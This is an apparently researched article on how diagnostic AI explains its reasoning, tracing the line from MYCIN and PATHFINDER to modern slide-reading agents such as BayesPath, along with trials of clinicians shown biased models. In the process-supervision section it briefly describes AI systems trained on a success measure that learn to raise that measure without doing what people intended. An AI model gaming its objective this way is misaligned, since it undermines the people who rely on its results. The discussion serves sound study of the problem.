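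MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics. It had several hundred if–then rules from medical experts, each with a number for how strongly it supported its conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, by finding rules that could settle the goal and checking whether their conditions held. It prompted the doctor for any facts it needed.

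A doctor using MYCIN could respond to its questions by typing WHY. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN displays a question about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, it prints the rule it is evaluating. It has already established three facts about the bacterium, including its shape and how it takes up a stain. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the bacterium belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again displays the next goal, which is to use the family to identify the species.

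The HOW command worked in the other direction, from a fact back to its source. When the doctor used it to ask about one of the three facts, MYCIN displayed the rule that had produced that fact. For another, it showed that the doctor had entered the fact in answer to question 11.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree of its goals and recorded every rule it tried and why any rule failed. The explanation program translated parts of this record into English.

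A blood sample may pick up bacteria from the skin, so one of MYCIN's goals was to decide whether each organism was a contaminant. Clancey writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN applied all its contaminant rules before it decided whether an organism was significant enough to treat. A doctor could therefore ask how MYCIN had excluded contamination and get an answer that cited particular rules and facts, whereas a slide classifier has no such step to ask about.

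### What the rules left out

William Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours them. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child and no other drug is available.

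The rules also hid the strategy behind them. One rule linked alcoholism to certain bacteria, but only in patients over 17. The rule's author had put the age condition first so that MYCIN would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic, not because age was evidence for the infection. MYCIN tried competing rules in order of their numbers, which depended on when someone had typed them in, so there was often no medical reason to give a doctor who wanted to know why one question came before another.

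These gaps led to bad teaching. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) gives an example in which a student suggests the bacterium *Neisseria* for a 34-year-old patient and gives the patient's age as a reason. The tutoring program replies that age is not evidence for this. MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to ages 15 to 55, but it had not yet established the rule's other conditions.

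Clancey concluded that explaining a rule takes three further kinds of knowledge: the strategy for using it, the categories that organise the facts, and the medical grounds for believing it. His next program, NEOMYCIN, stored strategy separately, in 75 general rules that mentioned no disease. Under one of these rules, the program looked for diseases that would explain a new finding if the finding was serious or no disease under consideration explained it. A headache needed no new explanation if the program was already considering meningitis. When a doctor asked the reason for a question about seizures, NEOMYCIN could reply that it was testing for meningitis as part of a larger plan.

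NEOMYCIN did much less to address medical grounds, which Clancey called a "bottomless pit" because every cause has a further cause. But the work led him to define a diagnosis as an argument connecting every abnormal finding to the process that produced it, rather than just the name of a disease. He complained that hundreds of programs were producing diagnoses without checking whether those diagnoses explained all the findings. On a pathology slide, such a check could draw attention to a fragment of tissue that the diagnosis does not explain.

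Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985), in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, showed what recording the grounds for a rule involves, using the example of a program that interprets borehole measurements. One of its rules identifies a certain kind of geological fault if a zone of distorted rock measures less than 50 feet along the borehole. This limit follows from assuming that the zone is less than 13 feet thick and lies at an angle of less than 75 degrees, since 13 / cos 75° is about 50. Both figures describe the Gulf Coast, but the rule does not include that condition. The rule also assumes that the borehole has not caved in and that the measuring tool was working.

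A record of which rules the program used would include none of this. The researchers therefore wrote out the assumptions by hand, so that a program could search them for the cause when the rule failed. A rule that assigns Gleason pattern 4 to cribriform glands similarly depends on the unstated assumptions that the tissue came from the patient's prostate and that processing did not distort the glands.

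Clancey later became more cautious about such records. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he described the grounds for a rule as an account of why its designers chose it, which people can use to improve the rule. He no longer saw these grounds as objective proof that a rule is correct, because people can find any number of reasons for or against one.

### PATHFINDER and the next question

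The nearest early equivalent in pathology was PATHFINDER, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983. (A different system, a slide-reading agent from 2025, has the same name.) PATHFINDER covered more than 60 lymph node diseases and did not process images. A pathologist looked through the microscope and selected findings from a list of more than 130 features, some from laboratory tests or the patient's history.

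Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, explain that the first version used rules. It went through them in a fixed order and asked many irrelevant questions, which frustrated the project's expert, Bharat Nathwani. Rules with strengths attached also combine evidence badly. Peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, makes appendicitis more likely. But if the patient also has signs of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, the rupture may explain the peritonitis, which makes appendicitis less likely. A rule from peritonitis to appendicitis would raise the probability of appendicitis anyway.

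The team switched to probabilities. For each disease, Nathwani estimated how common it was and how often it produced each finding. PATHFINDER then used Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | findings) = P(disease) × P(findings | disease) / P(findings)

The program chose its next question by calculating how much each possible finding would improve the diagnosis. If a correct diagnosis counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, diagnosing mononucleosis in the patient with a 90% chance of it has an expected value of 0.9. Suppose a further feature appears in 80% of Hodgkin's cases and 5% of mononucleosis cases. A pathologist would find it in 12.5% of patients like this one, and finding it would raise the probability of Hodgkin's disease to 64%, which changes the best diagnosis. Checking for the feature would make the diagnosis right 93.5% of the time, so the check raises the expected value by 0.035.

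PATHFINDER subtracted the cost of examining each feature from its value and recommended the feature with the highest result. If no feature was worth its cost, it advised the pathologist to stop. The real program replaced the 1 and 0 with estimates of how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be.

PATHFINDER looked only one finding ahead, so it could stop asking questions too early. For example, if two independent features each appear in 40% of Hodgkin's cases and 10% of mononucleosis cases, finding either one would raise the probability of Hodgkin's disease from 10% to only 31%. Neither seems worth checking on its own, but finding both would raise the probability to 64%. Heckerman and colleagues had not measured how often PATHFINDER stopped too early, but its questions almost always impressed Nathwani.

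The program justified each recommendation with a bar chart for the two leading diagnoses. In one example, it suggested looking for monocytoid cells, a type of lymphocyte, to distinguish early AIDS from a benign overgrowth of follicles. The chart showed the pathologist in advance that prominent monocytoid cells would strongly favour AIDS, while their absence would slightly favour the benign condition.

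PATHFINDER gave probabilities rather than recommending a final diagnosis. It left the decision to people because the best choice depended on how a patient weighed the risk of an untreated cancer against the harm of needless chemotherapy, and often changed when these preferences did.

In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) tested two versions of Pathfinder on 53 difficult cases. The first treated the features as independent within each disease, while the second recorded which features tend to occur together. The first version's best diagnosis matched the reference in 47 cases, and the second's in 50. They concluded that the second version was at least as accurate as the expert.

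The reference was Nathwani's own judgement, based on the same list of findings that PATHFINDER received, and he had also supplied the program's probabilities. The test therefore shows that PATHFINDER reproduced his inferences well, but not how often his diagnoses or the program's were correct.

### Why such systems were hard to build

The better version of PATHFINDER needed 74,854 probabilities. The team's software could derive most of them, but Nathwani had to estimate 13,736. Building this version took about 85 hours, and estimating the harm of each misdiagnosis took about 60 more. *Update on the Pathfinder Project* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) reports that Nathwani could not construct the full network of dependencies directly. The researchers had to invent a method that let him compare a few similar diseases at a time.

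Four experts first had to agree on what the features meant. One called Sternberg-Reed cells, a sign of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in 4 square centimetres of tissue, while another allowed up to ten.

Revising the estimates introduced new errors. If Nathwani judged that a disease never produced necrosis, nobody had to estimate how other features behaved when the two occurred together. If he later decided that the disease could produce necrosis, he had to supply those missing estimates, and it was easy to forget some. Despite careful checks, the team made several such errors, one of which affected a test case. Some of the original estimates were also wrong. Nathwani had ruled out clusters of a certain immune cell in most of the diseases, but began to see them there once he paid attention.

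MYCIN had similar problems. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote its rules to work out what the rules were for. Over time, the word "significant" had come to mean both that there was evidence of infection and that the sample was free of contamination. The program still worked, but its explanations became vaguer.

Despite these drawbacks, PATHFINDER led to a commercial version, Intellipath, which had about 200 users by 1992, and the team adapted the system to other tissues. Its more basic limitation was that a person had to recognise the features. A separate study by the team found that a non-specialist's mistakes in recognising them were large enough to hide the difference between the two versions of PATHFINDER. Modern networks learn directly from images, so nobody has to identify the features, but they lack the named findings that let people inspect PATHFINDER's reasoning.

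### Training on steps instead of answers

Developers can combine learning with explicit steps by training a system on the steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this approach, called process supervision, in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation. Developers divide the task into steps that people understand and train or judge each step separately, whereas under outcome supervision they train the whole system to get the final result right. For a prostate biopsy, they might train separate parts to find the tissue, detect artefacts, outline glands and name their shapes, each with its own labels.

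The essay gives two main reasons. First, some tasks, such as forecasts for the next 30 years, have no timely outcome to learn from. Second, a system trained only on a measure of success may learn to raise that measure without doing what people wanted. Shortcut learning on slides is a modest example of this second problem.

A component of an AI system does not necessarily do what its name suggests. Stuhlmüller and Byun use the example of MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that looks like a model of the game. Its developers trained all the components together to win, so that component does not have to represent the game in a way people could understand. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is the same problem, because a score labelled as one concept also carries other information that the model uses to make its prediction.

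The essay also gives the strongest argument against its own proposal, which is that training a whole system together can almost always improve its score on any one measure. In image and language processing, this approach replaced more structured systems. Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that a system built from clear steps could reject changes that make those steps less clear. A commenter on the Ought essay doubted that the system's owners would want this, because they would be under strong pressure to improve the final result. The commenter thought reusable parts were more likely to survive because they are cheaper. Pathology foundation models fit that prediction, since many developers use the same ones, but a reusable part can still be impossible to interpret.

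Most later evidence comes from mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps. To make the steps correct, they needed feedback on steps or a trained model that imitated it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained models to choose the best of many solutions to a problem. The model trained on human ratings of each step chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers. But in 2025 the company DeepSeek trained R1, a strong reasoning model, mainly by rewarding correct answers, and reported that rewarding steps brought too little benefit to justify the extra computation.

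The results of Uesato and colleagues are the most relevant to a surgeon who wants reasons for a diagnosis. A system can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and developers have little incentive to fix those steps if the system is judged only on accuracy.

Applying this to pathology is harder because people can check a line of algebra more reliably than a description of a gland. The pathologists who labelled tissue for GleasonXAI agreed less about features than about patterns. If reviewers disagree about a step, or approve it because it sounds right, training will reward convincing descriptions. Step labels would be more reliable for things a laboratory can measure, such as the width of a lesion or the number of tissue pieces.

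### Whether pathologists follow the steps they report

Developers who train a model on pathologists' steps also need to know whether pathologists take those steps. Heckerman and colleagues describe diagnosis as a cycle in which a pathologist notes some features, lists the diseases that fit, looks for features that would distinguish them, and repeats. Psychologists have found that doctors often work this way with patients.

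Lymph-node experts seemed to work differently. In Heckerman and Nathwani's experience, they typically saw many features at once and made a diagnosis immediately. When asked to list the features, they mostly reported those that confirmed that diagnosis. The researchers found it hard to train them to do otherwise, and practically impossible to tell whether the training had worked.

This is one team's experience, not a controlled experiment, but it affected how they tested PATHFINDER. When experts entered the findings, both versions tended to do well, presumably because the experts had chosen findings that pointed to their diagnosis. They therefore had a non-specialist enter the findings for the 53 cases.

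Clancey likewise found that the doctors he worked with often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not repeating steps they had consciously taken. But he also studied a doctor who taught an explicit strategy, such as asking general questions before narrowing down, and found that the doctor's best student followed it. People can therefore learn to reason in explicit steps, even if experts often don't.

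Recording how pathologists move around a slide reveals where they looked, without relying on their own accounts. Mercan, Shapiro and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Diagnostic Search Patterns in Digital Breast Pathology*, recorded 87 pathologists as they read breast biopsies. Some mostly moved across the slide at a constant magnification, while others zoomed in and out at different places. How much they moved at constant magnification did not predict their accuracy. There may be no single correct path for a model to copy, and a record of the path does not include what the pathologist concluded at each stop.

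A model trained on experts' stated reasons could learn to choose a diagnosis and then list whatever supports it. PATHFINDER's designers chose not to copy experts' reasoning. They took medical knowledge from Nathwani but combined it using the rules of probability, because doctors make predictable mistakes with uncertain evidence, such as forgetting how rare a disease is.

Reasons that come after a diagnosis can still help check it. Clancey observed that doctors often turn to causes only once they have a diagnosis, to see whether everything fits. An AI system could divide the work this way, with a predictive model proposing a diagnosis and a process model looking for findings that contradict it or suggest contamination. The findings would have to come from a person or program that did not know the proposed diagnosis. Otherwise the process model could receive the same kind of one-sided lists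 that made both versions of PATHFINDER look good.

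## Slide-reading agents and their evidence trails

PATHFINDER could show how each finding changed its diagnosis, but a pathologist had to find the features first. A slide-reading agent tries to do both. AlphaGalileo's *Intelligent agents chart a new path for pathology*, which summarises a July 2026 review, describes slide review as a series of decisions about where to move, when to zoom and whether there is enough information. The agent surveys the slide at low magnification, chooses a region, zooms in, describes the tissue, combines the description with earlier ones, and then either looks again or gives a diagnosis. Its evidence trail records each region it viewed, what it found there and how that changed the diagnosis.

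Developers usually build an agent from several models. *PathFinder*, unrelated to the 1980s program of the same name, has separate agents for triage, navigation, description and diagnosis. Whether the evidence trail explains the answer depends on how these parts are connected.

### Where agents get their reasons

*PathAgent* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines three existing models without further training. The first compares every tile at 5× magnification with the question and selects the closest 10%. The second, the pathology model Patho-R1, describes those tiles. The third, a small language model that receives only the text, then proposes an answer and assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is not, the language model generates a description of what is missing, and the system zooms in or retrieves other tiles, for up to five rounds. Choosing tiles at random instead lowered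 accuracy on one set of slide questions from 54.7% to 45.0%.

In one case, the system had to identify the type of carcinoma in a breast specimen. The first descriptions mentioned a tumour but not its type, so the language model requested higher magnification instead of answering. At 20×, Patho-R1 described dark nuclei of varying size, with inflammation and scarring around them, and the language model chose invasive ductal carcinoma.

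This trail reads well, but the wording of the question nearly determines the answer. Two of the four options were benign and could be ruled out because the question described the tumour as a carcinoma. The other two, "invasive ductal carcinoma" and "no special type", are the older and newer names for the same cancer.

*A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology* (Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2025) describes SlideSeek, a more elaborate system built around PathChat+, a vision-language model trained on more than a million pathology examples. A supervisor model receives a thumbnail of the slide, the tissue site and the patient's sex. It forms hypotheses and sends explorer models to particular coordinates, where PathChat+ describes the tissue. The explorers viewed an average of 47 regions per slide, at several magnifications, whereas covering all the tissue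 at 20× would have taken about 1,020 regions.

When the supervisor judges the evidence sufficient, it sends up to ten images to PathChat+, which makes the diagnosis. A separate model then writes the report and links each finding to exact coordinates, so a pathologist can check it. However, PathChat+ may have based its diagnosis on something else in those images.

SlideSeek also marks each case as high-confidence or uncertain. On a test of 150 slides covering 52 diagnoses, it was right in 82.7% of the 127 high-confidence cases and 65.2% of the 23 uncertain ones. As expected, accuracy was higher in the high-confidence cases, but 23 uncertain cases are too few to measure the difference well. These percentages imply that 22 of its 30 errors were in high-confidence cases.

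An agent can also learn where to look from pathologists. For *Pathology-CoT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recorded eight Stanford pathologists as they searched 137 lymph node slides for colorectal cancer metastases. The recordings averaged 257 changes of view per slide. Software reduced them to a list of stops, such as places where a pathologist paused for more than a second or zoomed quickly to full magnification. A small network trained on these stops proposes similar regions on new slides, and a vision-language model describes the regions and gives the diagnosis.

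Viewing records do not include reasons, so Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a reason for each stop, sometimes using comments the pathologist had made aloud. Two other pathologists reviewed the drafts and left more than 80% of the text unchanged. Text for a broad view averaged 152 words, and accepting a passage took 10 to 12 seconds, which leaves little time to compare it with the tissue. Much of the dataset is therefore a model's account that a second expert found acceptable, although Wang and colleagues say that it captures the thinking of experts. They acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced the reviewers.

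*CPathAgent* (2025) relied even more on a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning that the agent learned from, using image crops and fragments of the pathology report. That reasoning may depend on conclusions in the report, which the agent will not have when it reads a new slide.

Learning where to look seems to help. The agent trained on the Stanford recordings found all the metastases in a test at the same hospital and 97.6% of those in 321 Swedish slides. For the Stanford test, Wang and colleagues also report that 84.5% of the agent's positive calls were right and that its overall accuracy was 75.4%. The three Stanford results cannot all be true of the same slides, because a detector that misses nothing makes errors only among its positive calls, so its accuracy would be at least 84.5%.

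### Finding the evidence and reasoning from it

An agent can fail because it never views the right tissue, or because it views the right tissue and draws the wrong conclusion. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviPathBench*, a benchmark released in July 2026, separated these two failures with a formula:

p(y | s) = Σ p(y | path, s) × p(path | s)

Here s is the slide, y is a diagnosis, and a path is a series of regions, each inside the previous one, viewed at 2.5×, 10× and 40×. The term p(path | s) is the probability that the agent follows a given path, and p(y | path, s) is the probability that it then gives diagnosis y. The sum covers every possible path.

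Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of reaching a small tumour, and reports cancer 95% of the time when it reaches the tumour and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its chance of reporting the cancer is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.27. Perfect reasoning about the tumour would raise this only to 0.28, but doubling the chance of reaching the tumour would raise it to 0.44.

For the benchmark, ten pathologists marked 17,135 paths on 1,822 slides from TCGA. They wrote a finding for each magnification and a conclusion for each path. The table shows three tests that supply the evidence and offer four options per question, so guessing would score 25%.

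| Test | Best model | Pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the conclusion that fits the written findings | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| Choose the description that fits an image | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| Choose the image that fits a description | 67.7% | 92.3% |

The 93.4% is weaker evidence of diagnostic ability than it might seem, because the test contains no images and the pathologists' findings often point clearly to one of the four conclusions. On a sample of 1,500 questions, InternVL2.5-8B, the highest-scoring model in the table, scored 93.2% with the findings from all three magnifications and 90.9% with only the 10× finding. Most questions could therefore be answered without combining much evidence. Liao and colleagues warn against treating the result as a measure of open-ended diagnosis.

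Finding the tissue was much harder. In one test, a model received a description and had to place a box on the matching region. The researchers fixed the box at the correct size and measured its overlap with the pathologist's box as a share of their combined area. No model averaged as much as 0.09, a score at which two boxes of equal size share about a sixth of their area. Always choosing the centre of the surrounding region scored 0.25 at 10× and 0.28 at 40×, about three times as high as the best model. That rule probably benefits from how pathologists draw nested boxes, but it uses nothing from the image. Letting the models view twice as many regions mostly lowered their scores.

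In another test, models searched 190 breast cancer slides without a description to guide them. Each model scored tiles for signs of tumour and kept the best six at 2.5×, the best three within each of those at 10×, and the best two within each of those at 40×. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, kept 52.2% of all tumour tiles at 2.5×, 18.5% at 10× and 2.0% at 40×.

Most of this fall comes from the search rules. A model can keep at most 36 tiles at 40×, and a large tumour fills far more. The researchers also ran the search on 45 of the slides with a perfect scorer, which used the pathologists' outlines.

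| Hit rate on 45 slides | 2.5× | 10× | 40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.307 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.548 | 0.199 | 0.022 |
| Perfect scorer | 0.671 | 0.247 | 0.030 |

Gemini's hit rate was about four fifths of the perfect scorer's at the two lower magnifications and three quarters at 40×. A pathologist does not examine every part of a large tumour at 40× either. Missing a tumour that fills only a few tiles would be much more serious, but large tumours dominate these averages, so it is hard to tell from the hit rates how often that happened.

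Liao and colleagues conclude that finding evidence is the main bottleneck. The box test supports this better than the hit rates do. But the best model chose the wrong description for more than a third of the images it received, so directing an agent to the right region would not be enough.

### How BayesPath works

If a model regularly misreads a certain tissue, viewing more of that tissue can make a wrong diagnosis look better supported. Wong, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *BayesPath* that, in a test with 30 types of cancer, PathAgent diagnosed lung adenocarcinoma on 50% of the slides, although only 5% had it. Patho-R1 kept describing other cancers as lung cancer, and the language model treated each repetition as further support.

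BayesPath, released in November 2026, replaces the language model's judgement with a calculation. Like PATHFINDER, it uses Bayes' theorem to update a probability for each diagnosis on a list. The researchers call this set of probabilities the belief. BayesPath works in four stages:

1. Scan. CONCH, the image-and-text foundation model, compares every region at 5× with the name of each diagnosis. Some names score highly on almost any slide, so BayesPath divides each score by that name's average on other slides. The results form the initial belief.
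2. Look. While the belief is spread over many diagnoses, BayesPath mostly views new regions at random. As the belief narrows, it more often picks one of the likely diagnoses and views the region that best separates it from its rivals, zooming to 20× if it has already viewed that region. Patho-R1 describes each view.
3. Weigh. Another model scores how well the description supports each diagnosis. BayesPath then updates the belief.
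4. Decide. BayesPath stops when one diagnosis reaches 95%, or when it has viewed the thumbnail and 25 regions. It gives the most probable diagnosis as its answer.

Wong and colleagues found that any threshold from 70% to 99% in the last stage led to the same answers on all their test questions. PATHFINDER's stopping rule accounted for the harm of each possible mistake, but BayesPath uses the same threshold whether the alternative is a harmless condition or a cancer.

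### Correcting for repeated errors

When the answer options are the same for every slide, as with the 30 cancers, BayesPath reduces each view to a single reading, the diagnosis that the description supports most. It then uses a table of how often slides of each cancer produce each reading. In this table, 41% of views of ovarian cancer slides produce the reading "lung", compared with 14% for uterine cancer. A "lung" reading therefore favours ovarian over uterine cancer by 0.41 / 0.14, or about 2.9 to 1.

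BayesPath estimates this table without using any slide's true diagnosis. It starts with the initial estimate of each slide's diagnosis and counts how often slides that are probably ovarian produce the reading "lung". It uses the counts to revise its estimate of which slides are ovarian, then counts again, for 50 rounds. On the 30 cancers, the estimated error rates correlated at 0.78 with the real ones.

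Suppose five views of a slide all produce the reading "lung". If they were independent, the odds in favour of ovarian over uterine cancer would be 2.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 215 to 1. But the five views show the same tissue, and the same model described them, so the fifth reading adds little to the first. BayesPath raises the likelihood of each reading to the power 1/26, because it can view at most 26 images. After n "lung" readings,

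new odds = old odds × (0.41 / 0.14)^(n/26)

| "Lung" readings | Odds for ovarian over uterine if independent | Odds under BayesPath's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 5 | 215 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 26 | More than a trillion to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

The table starts from even odds. Five readings would raise the probability of ovarian rather than uterine cancer to 99.5% if they were independent, but only to 55% under BayesPath's rule. Even if all 26 views agree, together they count only as much as one reading at full weight.

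This is a cautious assumption rather than a measurement of how much the views overlap. The rule doesn't account for the partly separate evidence that views from opposite ends of a large specimen may provide. The weight of a reading also depends on how many images BayesPath is allowed to view. If the limit were 52, the same five readings would count half as much on a logarithmic scale for the same tissue.

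This caution brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. On the 30 cancers, the average gap between the two was 53 percentage points when readings were treated as independent and 10 under BayesPath's rule. When the researchers copied one description 16 times, 59% of the answers changed under the assumption of independence, compared with 9% under BayesPath's rule.

When a question has its own answer options, BayesPath cannot estimate a table of errors because no other slides share those options. It instead averages the support from all 26 possible views, counting unused views as neutral. In one example, four views supported adenocarcinoma and 20 supported the correct answer, squamous cell carcinoma. The belief in squamous cell carcinoma rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

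### Where the improvement comes from

Wong and colleagues compared BayesPath with other training-free agents, which combine existing models without training them on the task. PathNavigate, one of these agents, always uses 15 views.

| Test | BayesPath | PathAgent | PathNavigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 types of cancer | 75.3% | 14.5% | 6.2% |
| 20 organs, normal tissue | 83.4% | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Prostate cancer grade, six categories | 28.2% | 20.2% | 17.2% |
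| Questions written by pathologists | 47.7% | 38.5% | 46.9% |
| Other questions about TCGA slides | 58.4% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Average | 58.6% | 34.1% | 32.2% |

BayesPath's large lead comes from the first two tests, where it can learn from other slides with the same list of answers. It beat PathNavigate by less than a point on the two sets of questions. Its score of 28.2% on prostate grading is far too low for clinical use; guessing would score about 17%.

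To test the calculation separately from the choice of views, the researchers gave language models BayesPath's initial belief and its descriptions and asked them for the answer. The larger of two models averaged 46.3%, or 48.2% when instructed to keep a probability for each diagnosis and not to count repeated mistakes as separate evidence. An instruction to discount errors is evidently not enough if the model cannot tell which descriptions are wrong. BayesPath has compared readings across many slides, which gives it information that a model reading one slide at a time lacks.

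### What an evidence trail guarantees

BayesPath's trail lists every view, its magnification, its description and the belief after each update. Anyone with the initial belief, the readings and the table of errors can repeat the calculation and will get the same answer. They can also leave out one reading and calculate exactly how much it changed the final belief. The trail is therefore faithful to the calculation, and deletion tests are unnecessary.

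A language model that combines descriptions offers no such guarantee. When Wong and colleagues reversed the order of the descriptions, the smaller language model changed 21 to 33% of its answers, depending on the test, and the larger one changed 7 to 26%. None of BayesPath's answers changed. When reordering the findings changes the diagnosis, the findings alone do not explain it.

Wang and colleagues also changed the order of the regions and found that their agent's overall performance hardly varied. This is weaker evidence, because overall performance can stay the same while some answers become right and others become wrong. They expect order to matter more for other tasks, such as counting dividing cells along the edge of a tumour.

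The guarantee covers only the step from readings to answer. It does not cover why CONCH initially favoured a diagnosis, or why Patho-R1 described a particular view as lung cancer. Those outputs come from neural networks that can take shortcuts or report features that are not there, so the calculation could be correct even if every description were false.

On 17% of the slides in the 30-cancer test, no view produced a reading that matched the true diagnosis. BayesPath was still right on 39% of these slides, partly because it had learned which mistakes were typical of which cancer. In one example, most views of a prostate cancer produced the reading "lung". In the table of errors, the rate of "lung" readings was 60% on prostate cancer slides and 54% on lung cancer slides, so each "lung" reading counted slightly in favour of prostate. The probability BayesPath assigned to prostate cancer rose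 from 0.38 to 0.49, and it gave the right answer.

A thermometer that always reads two degrees low is still good evidence of the real temperature once someone knows the error, and this method works for the same reason. But a surgeon who asked for the reasons behind a diagnosis of prostate cancer would receive a series of descriptions of lung cancer, which a second pathologist who opened the same views would find wrong. The support for the diagnosis comes from error rates across many slides, and it holds only while the describing model keeps making the same mistakes. A new scanner or a software update could change them.

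On the 30 cancers, the 40% of answers in which BayesPath had the highest confidence were right 96.2% of the time, so a hospital laboratory could also use the system's confidence to decide which answers to send to a pathologist. The laboratory can use this evidence of how often the system is right without relying on any of the descriptions.

The trail also covers only the diagnoses on the list. BayesPath assumes that one of them is correct and divides all its probability among them. If the patient has a disease that is not on the list, the calculation will still rank a listed disease highest.

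### Whether any agent checks the specimen

None of these agents tests whether the tissue belongs to the patient. *SlideBank* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a system that explores a slide once and stores its findings for later questions. The system records a finding such as tumour necrosis as present, absent or unknown, with the coordinates of the supporting views. The model that describes each view also reports its confidence and sets a quality-control flag, and the system discards descriptions that fail either check.

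This could remove blurred or folded tissue, but a clean fragment from another patient could easily pass. SlideBank also sorts tissue into tumour, dead tissue, fat, connective tissue and "other", with no category for tissue that does not belong on the slide. PathChat+'s training included 8,034 examples that taught it to refuse questions unrelated to pathology. A question about a piece of bladder on a prostate slide is still about pathology, so this training would not make it refuse.

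Some agents could make contamination more dangerous. PathAgent selects the tiles that best match the question. If someone asks which carcinoma a slide shows and the only carcinoma is a floater, PathAgent would probably select tiles that show the floater. The evidence trail would then contain an accurate description of the carcinoma but no sign that the tissue came from another patient.

Adding "contaminant" to BayesPath's list would not solve the problem, because the listed diagnoses are alternatives and a slide can contain both the patient's own cancer and a stray fragment. The correction for repeated errors would also weaken the evidence for contamination. If one view showed foreign tissue so clearly that it alone favoured contamination by 1,000 to 1, the correction would raise that ratio to the power 1/26, reducing it to 1.3 to 1. The correction suits questions about tissue that appears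 in most views, but a small contaminant or metastasis may appear in only one.

A separate check would probably work better, and agents already have some of the information needed for it. SlideSeek's supervisor receives the coordinates of every piece of tissue on the slide, the tissue site and the patient's sex. If it also received the laboratory's description of the specimen, it could compare the number of pieces described with the number on the slide and report tissue that did not fit the stated site. Its published instructions are to examine the slide systematically for diagnosis, and they include neither comparison.

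Agents that read several slides from one patient could look for a slide that does not match the others, which might expose one that staff had filed under the wrong name. This would not help if all the slides came from the same mislabelled container, because they would match one another. *PlanPath* (2026) chooses among a patient's slides and combines evidence from them to answer questions about kidney and stomach cancer. Its developers present this as a way to reason about the whole patient, not as a check on identity.

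## Whether explanations help pathologists catch errors

A heatmap or an evidence trail protects a patient only if the pathologist reading it can recognise a wrong diagnosis and reject that diagnosis. Researchers can test this only by showing pathologists incorrect AI output.

### Heatmaps for deliberately biased models

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians worked from short descriptions of the patients and their chest X-rays.

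The clinicians saw two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy, and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a reasonably accurate model, and three used models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray with each prediction.

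| Predictions shown | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, so the biased models lowered accuracy far more than the heatmaps raised it. The researchers had meant the bias to be obvious. For example, when a model relied on age, the heatmap could highlight low bone density instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the bias and stop relying on the model.

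The experiment does not rule out that heatmaps help against bias. The 95% confidence interval for their benefit with biased models runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so they may have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. Unlike pathologists, who specialize in reading slides, the participants were not specialists in reading the X-rays they were shown.

Heatmaps helped specialists little in another experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this experiment as one of the more reliable.

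### Pathologists who follow a wrong answer

Recent trials have mostly compared pathologists working with and without AI. These trials can show how often pathologists accept wrong AI output, but not how much an explanation contributed.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) had eight pathologists diagnose 115 biopsies of the larynx twice, at least two weeks apart. In one round, the screen showed a model's diagnosis, its confidence score and an optional heatmap. With this help, the pathologists found 88.8% of invasive carcinomas, compared with 82.7% without it.

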